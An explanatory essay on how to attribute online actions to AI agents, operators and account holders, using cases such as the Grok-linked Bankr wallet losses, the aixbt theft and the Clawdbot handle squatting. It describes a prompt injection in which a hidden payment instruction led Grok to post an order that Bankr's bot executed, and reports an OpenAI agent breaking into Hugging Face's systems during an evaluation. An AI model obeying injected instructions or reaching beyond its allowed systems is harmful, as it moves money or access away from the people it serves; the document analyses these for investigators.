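# Attributing actions to AI systems when labels, handles and control differ

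## What an attribution has to establish

Attribution means connecting a recorded event to whoever caused it. Investigators of computer intrusions have long done this, and the problem now also arises in everyday online life because of AI agents. An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions such as transferring money, publishing posts, committing code or requesting web pages. Each action leaves a record, usually with a name on it. Often the name is only a label that somebody attached to the account, and it does not prove who controls the account.

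Several parties can be involved in one account, as in this invented example. A lamp shop has an account on a social platform under the handle (username) @AskAdaMarlow. Ada Marlow founded the shop and sold it two years ago, and the new owner kept the handle because customers knew it. A marketing agency opened the account and still holds the password. A freelance contractor set up a support bot that reads customers' messages and posts replies, and the contractor runs it on a rented server. The bot uses a language model that an AI company built and hosts. One Saturday evening, the account posts that a customer, whom it names, sent back an empty box to get a refund, when the customer had actually returned the lamp.

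Five parties are now connected to the post. The handle carries Marlow's name, though she no longer has anything to do with the shop. The agency has the password. The contractor is the operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. The AI company is the model's developer. The new owner is the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. In a small business one person might well fill three of these roles, but the customer cannot tell that from the post.

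### Control, authorship and responsibility

"Who did this?" combines three questions: who had the practical ability to make the account act or to stop it (control), whether a person or a model produced the action (authorship), and who has to answer for it (responsibility).

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin's 2016 Hoover Institution essay, similarly distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. George, a Chinese citizen, has broken into her machine from Greece. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Technical forensics may trace the attack from Arkansas to Greece. They can't establish who sat at the Greek keyboard, since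 somebody may have stolen George's login, and they are even less useful for establishing on whose behalf he acted. Lin assumes that somebody pressed the keys. With an AI agent, possibly nobody did, so authorship has to be established separately.

Several parties share control in the lamp shop case. The agency can log in and post. The contractor can also post, because its software holds an access token, a credential that lets a program post without the password. The platform can suspend the account. The AI company can stop the bot by cutting off its access to the model, but this does not let the company post. The new owner has no credential and can only give orders. Suppose the platform's logs show that the Saturday post came in through the contractor's token. That would point to the contractor's server or to someone who copied the token. We still would not know whether the bot composed the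 sentence or the contractor typed it into a script.

Suppose next that the model did compose it. It may have made an error. The contractor may have told it to name customers who cheat on refunds. Or a stranger may have sent the bot a message containing a prompt injection, text planted so that the model treats it as an instruction. The model is the author in each case, but the blame would fall differently. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar case, in which someone other than the agent's owner made the request and the owner had not configured access controls. It raises the question of which of them is at fault but does not resolve it.

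Responsibility for a post doesn't establish who wrote it either. On Monday the new owner may apologise, pay the customer and accept the blame. The customer then knows who is responsible for the post, but the owner never held the password and may not know whether someone at the agency wrote it.

Responsibility also depends on rules, which forensic work cannot supply. Lin draws a comparison with a missile fired from a navy ship in peacetime. By convention, states answer for their armed forces, so a government that blames a rogue captain has to prove it. AI agents have no such settled convention. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, so the customer has to rely on general law, such as defamation law. For cases with legal consequences, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026)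 requires a reliable path, subject to due process, from the agent's action to a definite legal principal, so monitoring everything an agent does would not be enough to assign legal responsibility.

That path can break even after an investigator has found the right agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "principal attribution failure" and traces it to shared credentials, agents that serve several principals without recording whom each task was for, and identity systems that do not link agents to accountable principals. The lamp shop's contractor could easily cause it by running one bot for twenty shops without logging which shop each reply belonged to. *Risks and Controls* treats such failures as a lapse that mature standards can already fix. Otsuka and colleagues are much less hopeful and regard the gaps in agent identity as structural. They disagree partly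 because they are considering different settings. Tying each agent to a named owner is mostly bookkeeping inside one firm, but it is harder when an agent passes work to another firm's agent, which passes it on again.

### Keys, signatures and wallets

Evidence about control often concerns who held a secret, such as a password. Blockchains and many identity schemes rely on a pair of mathematically related keys that a program generates. The owner keeps the private key secret and may publish the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government standard, describes these key pairs in detail. To sign a message, the owner's software typically condenses it into a short digest and computes a signature from the digest and the private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check that they match. The check fails if someone has altered the message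 since it was signed, and the method is designed so that nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes.

A valid signature therefore establishes that someone used a particular private key on exactly this message, but not who did. As NIST points out, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a body that both sides trust signs a statement binding a named owner to a public key. Even then, the owner may not be the only one with the private key. If another party generated the key pair, that party also knows the private key, and NIST requires that the owner be able to trust that party not to impersonate them.

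*Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that a crypto wallet is a device or program that stores private keys, not the assets themselves. The assets exist as entries on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, and the private key authorises transfers of them. The user alone controls access to the key under self-custody, while a service such as an exchange manages the key and controls access to it under third-party custody. When assets leave a wallet managed by a service, the blockchain shows that someone used the key, but the customer's request is in the service's own records. Similarly, a wallet labelled with the name of the chatbot Grok could depend on keys that Grok's developer has never held.

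A thief with a copy of the private key can sign as well as the owner can, and so can anyone who finds the seed phrase, a list of words that restores the wallet on another device. The owner cannot change a private key after a leak, as they could a password. The SEC bulletin's statement to investors that the two keys together prove their ownership of an asset is therefore too strong for attribution.

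API keys are weaker evidence still. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and an API key is a string sent with the request. According to Google's *Why and when to use API keys*, the key identifies the calling project, whereas an authentication token identifies the person using the project. Google's cloud help pages add that an API key does not identify the caller and ties the request to a project for billing and quotas. The AI company can learn from the contractor's key whose account to charge, but it cannot tell from the key alone whether a request came from the lamp shop's bot, another of the contractor's bots, or a thief with a copy of the key. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared API keys.

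### Instruction files and schedules

"The AI posted it" is vague even when it is true. Otsuka and colleagues separate the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. Thousands of unrelated agents may use the same model as the lamp shop's bot, but its configuration distinguishes it from them. The contractor can write most of that configuration in plain English.

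OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own machine, is a good example because its documentation is public. According to *Agent workspace*, the operator keeps a folder of text files for each agent. AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md describes the persona, tone and limits, and the software loads both in every session. The contractor might write in AGENTS.md that the bot should answer refund complaints in public, and in SOUL.md that it should be blunt. Either instruction would matter a good deal in attributing the Saturday post.

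OpenClaw stores credentials and session transcripts elsewhere on the machine, so an investigator who obtains only the instruction files can see what the agent was supposed to do but has no record of what it did. The folder holding those files is also the agent's working directory, and the agent can edit files there, so it may have written a given sentence in SOUL.md itself. If the version-control program git is present, OpenClaw sets up a new folder with a change history, which may help date an edit if someone saved the changes to it.

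An agent can also act when nobody has just written to it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a scheduled job, created at first setup, that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default with a prompt the operator can edit. The job keeps a run history. Reports from early 2026 describe an older arrangement built around a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which OpenClaw no longer reads when it runs. One of them is 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents where people can also post through the agents' accounts. 10a Labs says these agents have "delegated agency", meaning that people write the instructions and automated systems carry them out. The term fairly describes a configured agent, but it cannot show that the agent, rather than its operator, wrote a given post. The same doubt applies to MJ Rathbun, an account presented as belonging to a coding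 agent.

### Evidence, and who can see it

No single party holds everything the customer would need.

| Evidence | Control | Authorship | Responsibility | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public records: posts, blockchain transfers, code history | Which account or key acted, and when | Wording and style, both weak | Whose name the account used | Anyone |
| Platform logs | Which login or token, from which network address | Whether the post came through the website or a program | Who opened the account | The platform; investigators with legal authority |
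| Model provider's logs | Which customer account called the model | What the model received and returned | Instructions sent with the request | The model provider |
| Keys and passwords | Who could have acted | Very little | Who had the job of guarding them | Their holders and any custodian |
| Timing | Who had access at that moment | Signs of a schedule | Whether anyone had time to intervene | Anyone, for public actions; the operator, for the schedule |
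| Statements, contracts and instruction files | Who says they had access | What the parties admit or deny | Who asked for what, and on what terms | The parties, unless they publish |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why the evidence for an attribution is hard to put together. The injured party sees the harmful action and the account it came from. The model provider has detailed logs tied to customer accounts, but it does not see what the agent does in the outside world and cannot quickly pick out one session among many running at once. The operator, who controls the prompts, the tools and the server, may not want to help. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew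 whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

For the lamp shop, the best evidence of authorship would be a match between the provider's log and the post. If the log records the model returning the false sentence at 19:41 and the post went up at 19:42, the model almost certainly composed it. The contractor could still have explicitly asked for that sentence, and the inputs recorded in the same log should show whether he or she did. If the sentence is missing from the log, a person may have written it, or the bot may have used another company's model that evening.

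Investigators need legal authority or voluntary cooperation to get such logs, and they must act quickly. Lin describes investigators who subpoena an internet provider for the name behind an address and find that the provider has already deleted the entry or that many customers shared the address. Chocron and colleagues accept that these methods work for individual incidents, but worry about volume because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations.

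Timing evidence is easier to get and easier to misread. Posts on the half hour suggest a scheduler, but a person can schedule text written in advance. Irregular times are poor evidence that a person was posting. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the software deliberately shifts the times of scheduled tasks so that they do not all call the API at once, and a task that comes due while the agent is busy has to wait. Statements also need checking, because after an embarrassing post the agency, the contractor and the owner may all find it convenient to blame the bot. Lin's advice on intrusions applies well enough here. A single clue is seldom decisive, so investigators need either a few that point strongly to one party or many that point to it weakly.

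It makes sense for an investigator to start with what anyone can check, first reading the record of the action and then testing whether the name attached to it is accurate. The next step is to find out who had control when the action occurred, because this determines whose logs are worth requesting. With those logs, the investigator can weigh whether a person or a model produced the action, then record the result, including what is still unknown. Assigning responsibility comes last because it depends on all the earlier answers and on rules that the evidence cannot provide.

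## Reading a wallet tag

A blockchain publicly records addresses and the transfers between them. An address is a long string of letters and digits with no name attached. Explorers, the websites where people look up transfers, show names called explorer tags beside some addresses. In May 2026, several news sites reported that a stranger had taken tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000 from the wallet of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. To decide whether the wallet was Grok's, an investigator has to know where such tags come from and who could transfer tokens out of the wallet.

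### Etherscan's name tags

Etherscan runs explorers for the Ethereum blockchain and dozens of other networks, including BaseScan for Base, the network that holds the wallet in question. According to Etherscan's *Public Name Tags, Labels & Public Notes*, a public name tag indicates who owns an ordinary address, one that a private key controls. If the address holds a program, known as a contract, the tag may give the program's purpose instead.

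When deciding whether to add a tag, Etherscan's curators consider whether the owner wants the address on display and whether the public has an interest in it. They tag an individual only after that person has publicly said the address is theirs. Most tags link to their source, and anyone can suggest a new tag through a contact form. Etherscan also sorts addresses into categories it calls labels, such as "stablecoin".

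A public declaration is weaker evidence of control than a signature. Etherscan accepts that people sometimes claim addresses that are not theirs, and it takes reports of false tags. To have a tag removed under Etherscan's *Public Name Tag Removal*, the owner of an ordinary address has to sign a set message with that address, which shows that the sender can use its private key. The published rules therefore require better proof from an owner who wants a tag taken down than from one who wants it put up. Etherscan may still refuse in the public interest, for example when the tag warns of phishing, so a tag that has stayed up for years doesn't mean that the owner agrees with it.

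Finding the same tag in several places does not necessarily confirm it, because the copies may come from one record. Etherscan supplies tags to all its explorers from a single dataset, which it also offers to wallet apps, analytics services and compliance teams. Etherscan's *Get Metadata for an Address*, a page for programmers, gives a sample record with the tag "Coinbase 10", a web link and the time of the last update. The link goes only to the exchange's home page, so a reader would have to look elsewhere for evidence that the address belongs to Coinbase.

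### Arkham's entities, labels and tags

Arkham, a blockchain analytics company, also tries to identify owners who have not come forward. Arkham (2026) describes three kinds of name. An entity is a group of addresses that belong to one person or organisation. A label names a single address, such as "Binance Hot Wallet #3". A tag describes what an address has done or what type of actor it represents, such as "Hacker" or "Whale" (a holder of large amounts).

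Arkham's AI system, its analysts and members of the public produce these names. Members of the public submit information through a marketplace and receive Arkham's cryptocurrency in return, after the Arkham Foundation reviews their submissions. Arkham calls its tags objective records of events on the blockchain. That is fair for the tag on addresses associated with Bitcoin's first block, but much less so for "FOMO User", which Arkham gives to traders who seem to buy out of fear of missing out. Arkham infers that motive from their public trades. Naming an entity can also involve inference, as when Arkham's researchers identified the "probable" holdings of Bitcoin's unknown inventor. In a disclaimer at the end of the guide, Arkham declines to vouch for the accuracy of what it publishes there.

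Arkham users can add their own labels. According to Arkham's *Private Labels*, a custom label or entity always overrides the official one, and only the user who made it can see it unless that user shares it. Suppose the lamp shop's angry customer decides that an address must be Ada Marlow's, labels it with her name and posts a screenshot. The screenshot would show the customer's guess where Arkham's own label normally appears, so other people could easily mistake it for the company's conclusion.

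Etherscan has a similar feature, *Private Address Name Tags*, whose tags are visible only to the logged-in user who wrote them. These tags can't mislead other visitors to the site, but they can mislead people looking at a screenshot. A quick way to rule out a private tag is to open the same address while logged out or from another account.

A public tag is evidence that somebody connected a name with an address and that a company published the connection. It does not establish that the named party holds the private key, agreed to the tag or caused any particular transfer. Even a correct tag on an exchange's address does not identify the customer who requested a withdrawal.

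### How Grok came to have a wallet

Grok answers users on X through the account @grok. The service Bankr lets X users trade cryptocurrency by writing to its bot, @bankrbot, in ordinary language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each account that interacts with the bot for the first time, so nobody at xAI had to ask for one for @grok.

On 7 March 2025, an X user asked Grok to name a token that Bankr could create. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, with the trading symbol DRB, and the token was created on Base through Clanker, a program that launches tokens and pays their creator a share of the trading fees.

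Accounts differ on who launched the token. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) says that the user deployed it through Bankr. Coinlive reported that Bankr's bot misunderstood Grok's answer and acted on it. Base's X account announced that Grok had launched a token and that its "AI-controlled wallet" was collecting fees, in a post that ForkLog (2025) reproduced. ForkLog also quoted Grok's reply, which reads as a suggestion to the user and contains no order to Bankr. The fees nevertheless went to the wallet tied to @grok, as they would if Bankr had treated Grok as the customer. Coinlive's account fits these two facts best, and under that account "Grok launched a token" is a poor description of what happened.

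Coinlive reports that a user at the time needed 5 million of Bankr's own tokens, worth about $1,000, to launch anything, and that Grok's wallet had none to spare. A member of the public sent the wallet the tokens it needed to act.

The new token's total market value reached $38 million within three days, according to Peaster. Base counted more than $200,000 in fees for the wallet by 10 March, and Bankr's developer spoke of $270,000. *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, by mleejr, put the total close to $1 million by the end of the month. The balance grew because people traded DRB and code forwarded a share of the fees, though writers at the time described Grok as earning this money. Anyone can pay into an address without its holder doing anything, so a growing balance doesn't show that the holder is active, or even aware of the wallet.

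The first loss came later on 7 March, when a user got Grok to hand over about 4 ETH (the currency of Ethereum, also used on Base) from those fees. Bankr then stopped its bot from responding to Grok. Peaster quotes Bankr's founder (known as Deployer or 0xDeployer) as saying this would protect the future fees. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) gives a different reason: the 17 tokens Bankr had created after exchanges with Grok. Both reasons may be true. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* quotes the founder as saying that Grok was not designed to manage a wallet responsibly, which applies to both problems.

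### The name on the wallet

None of the main reports on the 2026 loss gives the exact wording of a tag on this wallet or identifies who set it. John, in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, calls the wallet "labeled" and says anyone could see it on BaseScan, but does not quote the label. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* calls it "verified" without explaining who had verified what. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also calls it "verified", while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* refers to "Grok's wallet". None of the four offers any evidence of verification, though someone who read them all might think that several organizations had confirmed the owner.

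It isn't clear how Etherscan's rules would apply to Grok, because they provide for tags that refer to an organisation or an individual, and a chatbot is neither. xAI could have declared the address as its own, but none of these reports mentions such a declaration. John reports that after the 2026 loss, Grok posted about an attack on "its" Bankr wallet. A language model's post is weak evidence of ownership, though, because the model may be repeating claims from users or news stories.

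To remove a tag by the normal route, xAI would need a signature from the tagged address. It would have to get that signature through Bankr, the company whose automatic sign-up created the wallet.

### The transfer of 4 May 2026

Sometime after March 2025, Bankr rewrote the software behind its bot and left out the block on Grok. The founder disclosed this after the second loss. On 4 May 2026, an attacker used a prompt injection against Grok, hiding a payment instruction in a post. Grok's public reply repeated the instruction in plain language and addressed it to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from its customer and sent 3 billion DRB from the wallet.

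John gives the transfer's identifier and block number, 45543997, so anyone can look up the amount and the receiving address on the blockchain. The prompt that made Grok write the reply is less certain, because the attacker deleted the post. CryptoSlate could not review it and relied on other people's posts about it. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026) prints an approximate wording that Grok supplied when users asked it afterwards. Because that wording is a reconstruction by the chatbot that was deceived, an investigator would want X's copy of the original post.

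The reports also differ on whether the attacker supplied a membership token. Bankr sold memberships as NFTs, which are unique tokens, and a wallet holding one could do more. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says that the attacker gave Grok's wallet this token, which unlocked its full ability to send money. John and MEXC give the same account, but CryptoSlate says that the attacker found the token already in a Grok-associated wallet.

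This difference affects the attribution. If the attacker sent the token, a stranger changed what the wallet was allowed to do, without anyone's permission, just as a stranger had enabled the first launch in 2025. If the token was already there, the attacker only noticed an opening that someone else had made. An NFT transfer is a public record with a sender and a time, so comparing it with the attacker's known addresses should show which version is right without relying on anyone's testimony.

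Reported values for the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto alone gives both "roughly $150,000" and a figure near $174,000 for the moment of transfer. These are different prices for the same 3 billion tokens. At $174,000, each token was worth about 0.006 cents, and MEXC notes that DRB traded in very small volumes and that its price crashed after the theft before recovering. A record of the loss should therefore give the number of tokens, with a time and source for any dollar value.

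Reports of the return conflict more seriously. Bankr's founder said that 80% had come back and that the rest would be discussed with the DRB community. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker was keeping some of the funds as an informal reward for finding the flaw. According to BeInCrypto, the DRB Task Force, a group that spoke up for the token's community, rejected this, calling the transfer theft and saying that the attacker offered to return 80% only after people had obtained his personal details. MEXC, however, reported that the wallet got everything back in ETH and USDC, a token that tracks the dollar.

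Some of the conflict may come from the change of currency. If the attacker sold the DRB and sent back other assets, "80%" could mean 80% of the tokens' value at their original price or 80% of the sale proceeds. The two can differ a good deal when a large sale pushes the price down. The public record of incoming payments would show how much arrived, but not whether the attacker was entitled to keep any of the funds.

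### Who could make the wallet pay

After the loss, Bankr said in a statement that BeInCrypto reproduces that the wallet was tied to Grok's X account and that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". Bankr also said it did not hold the keys. If this were the whole truth, whoever ran @grok would be mostly responsible for the wallet's security.

*From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), an article by Privy, whose wallet technology Bankr used, says that customers could sign in to Bankr's companion website with their X login. Somebody who took over @grok, or xAI staff with access to the account, could therefore probably have moved the money, either on the website or by posting an order.

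But both thieves only wrote to the account, as millions of people do, and got a reply they could use. Neither had taken it over. In March 2025, Bankr had also stopped the wallet from acting on @grok's posts, while control of the X account stayed the same. Bankr's rewrite later restored the posts' power over the wallet, apparently by accident. A company that can connect an account to a wallet and disconnect it has much of the control over that wallet.

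The claim about keys needs more care. Privy's article says that Bankr used "server wallets", which Privy manages for users and which let Bankr's bot carry out transactions for them. An early Privy guide for programmers says that the developer has operational control of server wallets, unlike wallets whose users control their own keys, and names Bankr as an example. Privy's security documentation says that developers control server wallets and can export the keys, and that no end user is involved in signing.

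So Bankr could truthfully say it had no key stored on its own machines and still have been able to get a signature whenever it asked for one. Privy says it never stores a complete key either. Its system generates the key inside protected hardware, splits it into two shares and brings them together briefly to sign, and Privy says it cannot sign on its own initiative. Under this design nobody holds the complete key most of the time, so it is more useful to ask who can cause a signature.

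Privy also publishes instructions for building a bot like Bankr's. The bot keeps a database that matches each X user to a wallet. A language model converts each incoming post into a structured request, and the bot finds the wallet and sends the transaction. Everything after the user's post happens on the developer's side. This matches what observers saw in May 2026, when no one at xAI seems to have approved or signed anything.

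Base's documentation is less helpful. One page says that Bankr stores and manages the keys, while another describes a Bankr wallet as "self-custodied", which would normally mean the opposite. Both pages concern a wallet that people install for their own agents, which may work differently from the one Bankr made for @grok. They mainly show that one adjective on a help page isn't enough to settle who has custody of a wallet.

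Privy's description of Bankr dates from March 2025, and Bankr may have changed its arrangements before the second loss. Privy lets developers choose between several set-ups, including one in which the user and developer share the power to sign. This wallet's configuration on 4 May 2026 would show what Bankr could do alone, and Bankr and Privy are the ones likely to have it. On the public evidence, Bankr's statement is right that control of the X account would probably have been enough to move the money, but wrong to imply that nobody could have moved it without that control.

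| Party | What it could cause | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | A transfer, by posting as @grok or signing in to Bankr with the X login | Replies that contain payment orders, by changing or filtering what Grok posts |
| Bankr | A transfer, because its software turned posts into transactions; possibly one without any post, depending on the set-up | The transfer, by ignoring Grok's replies as it had in 2025, or by limiting amounts and recipients |
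| Privy, the key-holding service | No transfer on its own, by its own account | Transfers outside whatever rules the developer had set |
| The Grok model | A reply that Bankr would take as an order; no signature | The loss, if it had declined to repeat the instruction, though it had already failed once |
| A stranger writing to Grok | The reply, and through it the transfer; also a change in permissions, if the membership token was a gift | Nothing |

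Bankr had the most direct means of preventing the transfer. It knew that Grok could be tricked, because this had happened fourteen months earlier, and it had already built a fix. It has since blocked Grok again, more strictly, and according to BeInCrypto it added an option to ignore orders sent as X replies. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, an undated help page, lists a default limit of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. The May transfer was at least 300 times that limit, so either the limit did not exist yet or it did not apply to this wallet.

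BeInCrypto quotes Bankr and the DRB Task Force on what happened to the money, but nobody from xAI. According to the founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet. "Grok's wallet" is therefore a strange phrase for an investigator to rely on, since the story doesn't present xAI, the company behind Grok, as an owner who lost something.

### A similar transfer with a different cause

On 18 March 2025, less than two weeks after the first Grok loss, about 55 ETH (roughly $100,000) left a wallet belonging to aixbt, an AI agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. On the blockchain alone, the transfer looked much like the Grok case, with a payment going from a wallet associated with a well-known bot to an address that should not have received it.

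The maintainer, known as rxbt, gave a different explanation. Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH* reproduces a statement in which rxbt said that a hacker got into the operator's secure dashboard for the agent at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two malicious replies. The maintainer insisted that the AI and the X account were fine. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported this denial but also wrote that the attacker appeared to have coaxed the bot through a series of posts. It acknowledged that no detailed technical account existed at the time.

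The maintainer wrote that the hacker queued "replies", but Digital Money Box's summary and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* both changed the word to "prompts". If they were replies, the hacker wrote the words that went out under aixbt's name, and the model may have composed nothing. If they were prompts, the model read the hacker's text and decided how to respond, which is closer to what happened with Grok. The maintainer's wording is the better source for what the maintainer claimed, but the maintainer has a stake in people continuing to trust the agent. The dashboard's access logs would be much stronger evidence.

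A public post doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because Grok's reply appeared on X before the tokens moved, and replies apparently triggered the aixbt payment too. Grok's model wrote its reply after being manipulated by an outsider, whereas an intruder inserted the aixbt replies from inside the operator's system, if the maintainer is right. John mentions another cause, a coding error that made an OpenAI developer's bot send about $250,000 in tokens to a stranger.

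The remedies therefore differ. Bankr could protect Grok's wallet by ignoring Grok. The same fix would not have protected aixbt's wallet. Its maintainer instead moved to new servers, changed the keys and shut down the dashboard while adding security.

### Before writing "X's wallet"

An investigator can do most of these checks in about an hour using public pages. The last two may need help from the companies involved.

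1. Open the address on the explorer while logged out, and copy the tag's exact wording, its source link and, if available, the date of its last update. If the only evidence is a screenshot, the name may be one user's private label.
2. Follow the source link. A page on which the named party publishes the address is good evidence. A home page or a news story that uses the word "verified" is not.
3. Look for a message signed with the address. If there is one, work out who could have obtained that signature, since a service may sign on a customer's behalf.
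4. Go through the incoming transfers as well as the outgoing ones. Gifts from strangers can inflate a balance, and in Bankr's system they could also unlock permissions.
5. Find out who created the wallet and whose software can make it sign. Read the key-holding service's own documents, and check that they describe this type of wallet at the time of the transfer.
6. Establish what set off the transfer. It may have been a post, a request with an API key, a login to a dashboard or a fault in the code, and the blockchain will look much the same in each case.

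For this wallet, the first three checks reveal little, and the fifth points to Bankr and Privy. An accurate report could call it "the wallet that Bankr created for the X account @grok". This is longer than "Grok's wallet", but readers learn from it which company to ask for the logs.

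## Checking social handles and code authorship labels

Bankr tied its wallet to the X account with the handle @grok. Handles are less stable than blockchain addresses, because an account holder can change their handle and a stranger may then register the old one. Posts by @clawdbot on consecutive days could therefore come from different parties. Author names on code raise a similar problem, since people and programs can usually fill them in without proving who they are.

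### The Clawdbot rename

Peter Steinberger launched OpenClaw in late 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Anthropic objected to the name's resemblance to Claude, its family of models, and Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January 2026. According to Yellow, a cryptocurrency news site, about ten seconds passed between his releasing the old GitHub and X names and claiming the new ones, and cryptocurrency promoters took the old names. It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?* gives a slightly different order, in which a squatter took @clawdbot on X first, and Steinberger panicked, made a mistake while renaming his GitHub account and lost that username too.

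Some reports could mislead an investigator about what happened to Peter Steinberger's accounts. Fortune (2026) wrote that bad actors "briefly hijacked his accounts", which sounds like a stolen login. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reported that he asked for help recovering the project's code repository on GitHub. But Steinberger blamed errors in the rename, according to Okoth (2026) in *ClawdBot Creator Disowns Crypto After Scammers Hijack AI Project Rebrand*, and anyone can register a released name without the previous holder's password. An intruder would have gained the accounts' private messages and perhaps the ability to change the code, whereas someone who registers a released name gets an empty account and benefits from people who still trust the old name.

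The squatters used the names to launch or promote tokens, falsely claiming that Steinberger was involved. Yellow reports that one token briefly reached a market value of $16 million. Market value is the price of one token multiplied by the number in existence, so it doesn't measure what buyers lost or what the promoters made. The price had fallen 96% in 24 hours when Protos reported on the token.

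It is less clear whether the squatters created that token or only advertised it. Yellow says they launched it, while Protos says only that someone had "previously" launched a token on the Solana blockchain. Solana's public record shows when the token appeared. If that was before the squatters had the names, they could have promoted it under those names but not launched it under them.

Steinberger said that he would never issue a coin and that any project naming him as a coin's owner was a scam. Cryptocurrency traders still messaged him constantly, flooded the project's Discord server and urged him to "claim" the fees from tokens that others had launched in his name. Grok's wallet had collected similar fees. Steinberger refused to take the money, which was also sensible for attribution, because a payment would have given the promoters real evidence of a connection to him. Fortune reported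 that he later told the podcaster Lex Fridman he had been close to crying and had nearly deleted the project. The project's Discord server now bans all mention of cryptocurrency, and Yellow describes a user who lost access after mentioning Bitcoin in a technical discussion.

Steinberger soon recovered the GitHub name, and Protos expected recovering the X account to take another day. On 30 January the project became OpenClaw and secured the X handle @openclaw, with a gold checkmark. OpenClaw's history of the renames mentions scammers who made GitHub profiles for a "Head of Engineering at OpenClaw". GitHub users write their own profiles, so the scammers didn't have to take a name from anyone.

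### Account numbers and archived pages

X and GitHub give each account a number that stays the same when its handle changes. A squatter who opens an account under the old handle gets a different number, so an investigator who has recorded the number can tell whether two posts under one handle came from the same account. This check won't detect a stolen login, because the intruder posts from the original account.

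Software can also mistakenly treat a handle as an account. If a service like Bankr matched wallets to handles instead of account numbers, a person who registered a released handle might get control of the previous holder's wallet.

An archived page is a dated copy kept by an independent service. It preserves the profile text, links and posts that visitors saw, which is most useful after the original holder has recovered the handle and the squatter's posts are gone. But someone has to save the page while it is still up, and the copy can't show who was logged in.

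A useful record of the token promotion would give the handle, account number, post link and UTC time. The sentence "Clawdbot promoted a token" leaves out these details, which would clear Steinberger.

### The possession test

An investigator can test someone's claim to run an account by privately sending them a random code and asking to see it posted from the account within ten minutes. If the code appears, the claimant can make the account post or get someone else to do so. The code has to be new, because otherwise the claimant could point to an old post or copy the code from another check.

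Passing the test is evidence that the claimant has access to the account at that moment. On the day of the rename, the squatter could have passed it for @clawdbot and Steinberger would have failed, but a week earlier the results would have been reversed. For an earlier action, the investigator needs evidence from that time, such as the platform's login records or an old post linking to a website that the claimant already ran. An agent that signs its web requests would leave such evidence as it acts.

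The test also can't establish that nobody else had access. In the lamp shop example, the agency and the contractor would each pass, so a pass by one wouldn't rule out the other. A leak gives access to people the investigator may not know about, as when Moltbook exposed the keys that its agents used to post.

Chatbot accounts need a different version of the test. @grok answers members of the public, so a stranger with no access to the account could ask it to repeat the code and might well succeed. A better test is to ask for a change to the profile description or the deletion of a named post, since a user normally can't get either by talking to the chatbot.

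### Whose statement is a chatbot's post?

In late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of women and children to show them in underwear or bikinis, and Grok did so publicly. On 31 December, Grok's account posted an apology, signed "Sincerely, Grok", for a sexualised image of two young girls. Newsweek reported in a headline that Grok had apologised.

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reports that a user had asked Grok for the apology, requesting a "heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". When asked for a "defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that too, dismissing the image as "just pixels" and telling critics to log off. Anyone who treats the apology as xAI's position would have to treat the defiant post as xAI's position too.

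The account also contradicted itself without such requests. On 2 January it told one user that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", according to Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children*. The same day it told another user that it did not generate images of children in bikinis, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. On 1 January it had written that it had "reviewed recent interactions" and found isolated cases, but a language model can write this whether or not anyone has reviewed anything.

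The Daily Beast article quotes the chatbot's replies and says X had not responded to a request for comment, but despite its headline, it contains no admission from X. Reuters later changed a headline about the lapses that had used "Grok says". *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age, objects that such headlines lead readers to believe somebody at xAI has found the problem and is fixing it. This objection doesn't depend on whether Grok is sentient, so an investigator only has to ask whether anyone with authority at xAI wrote or approved the words.

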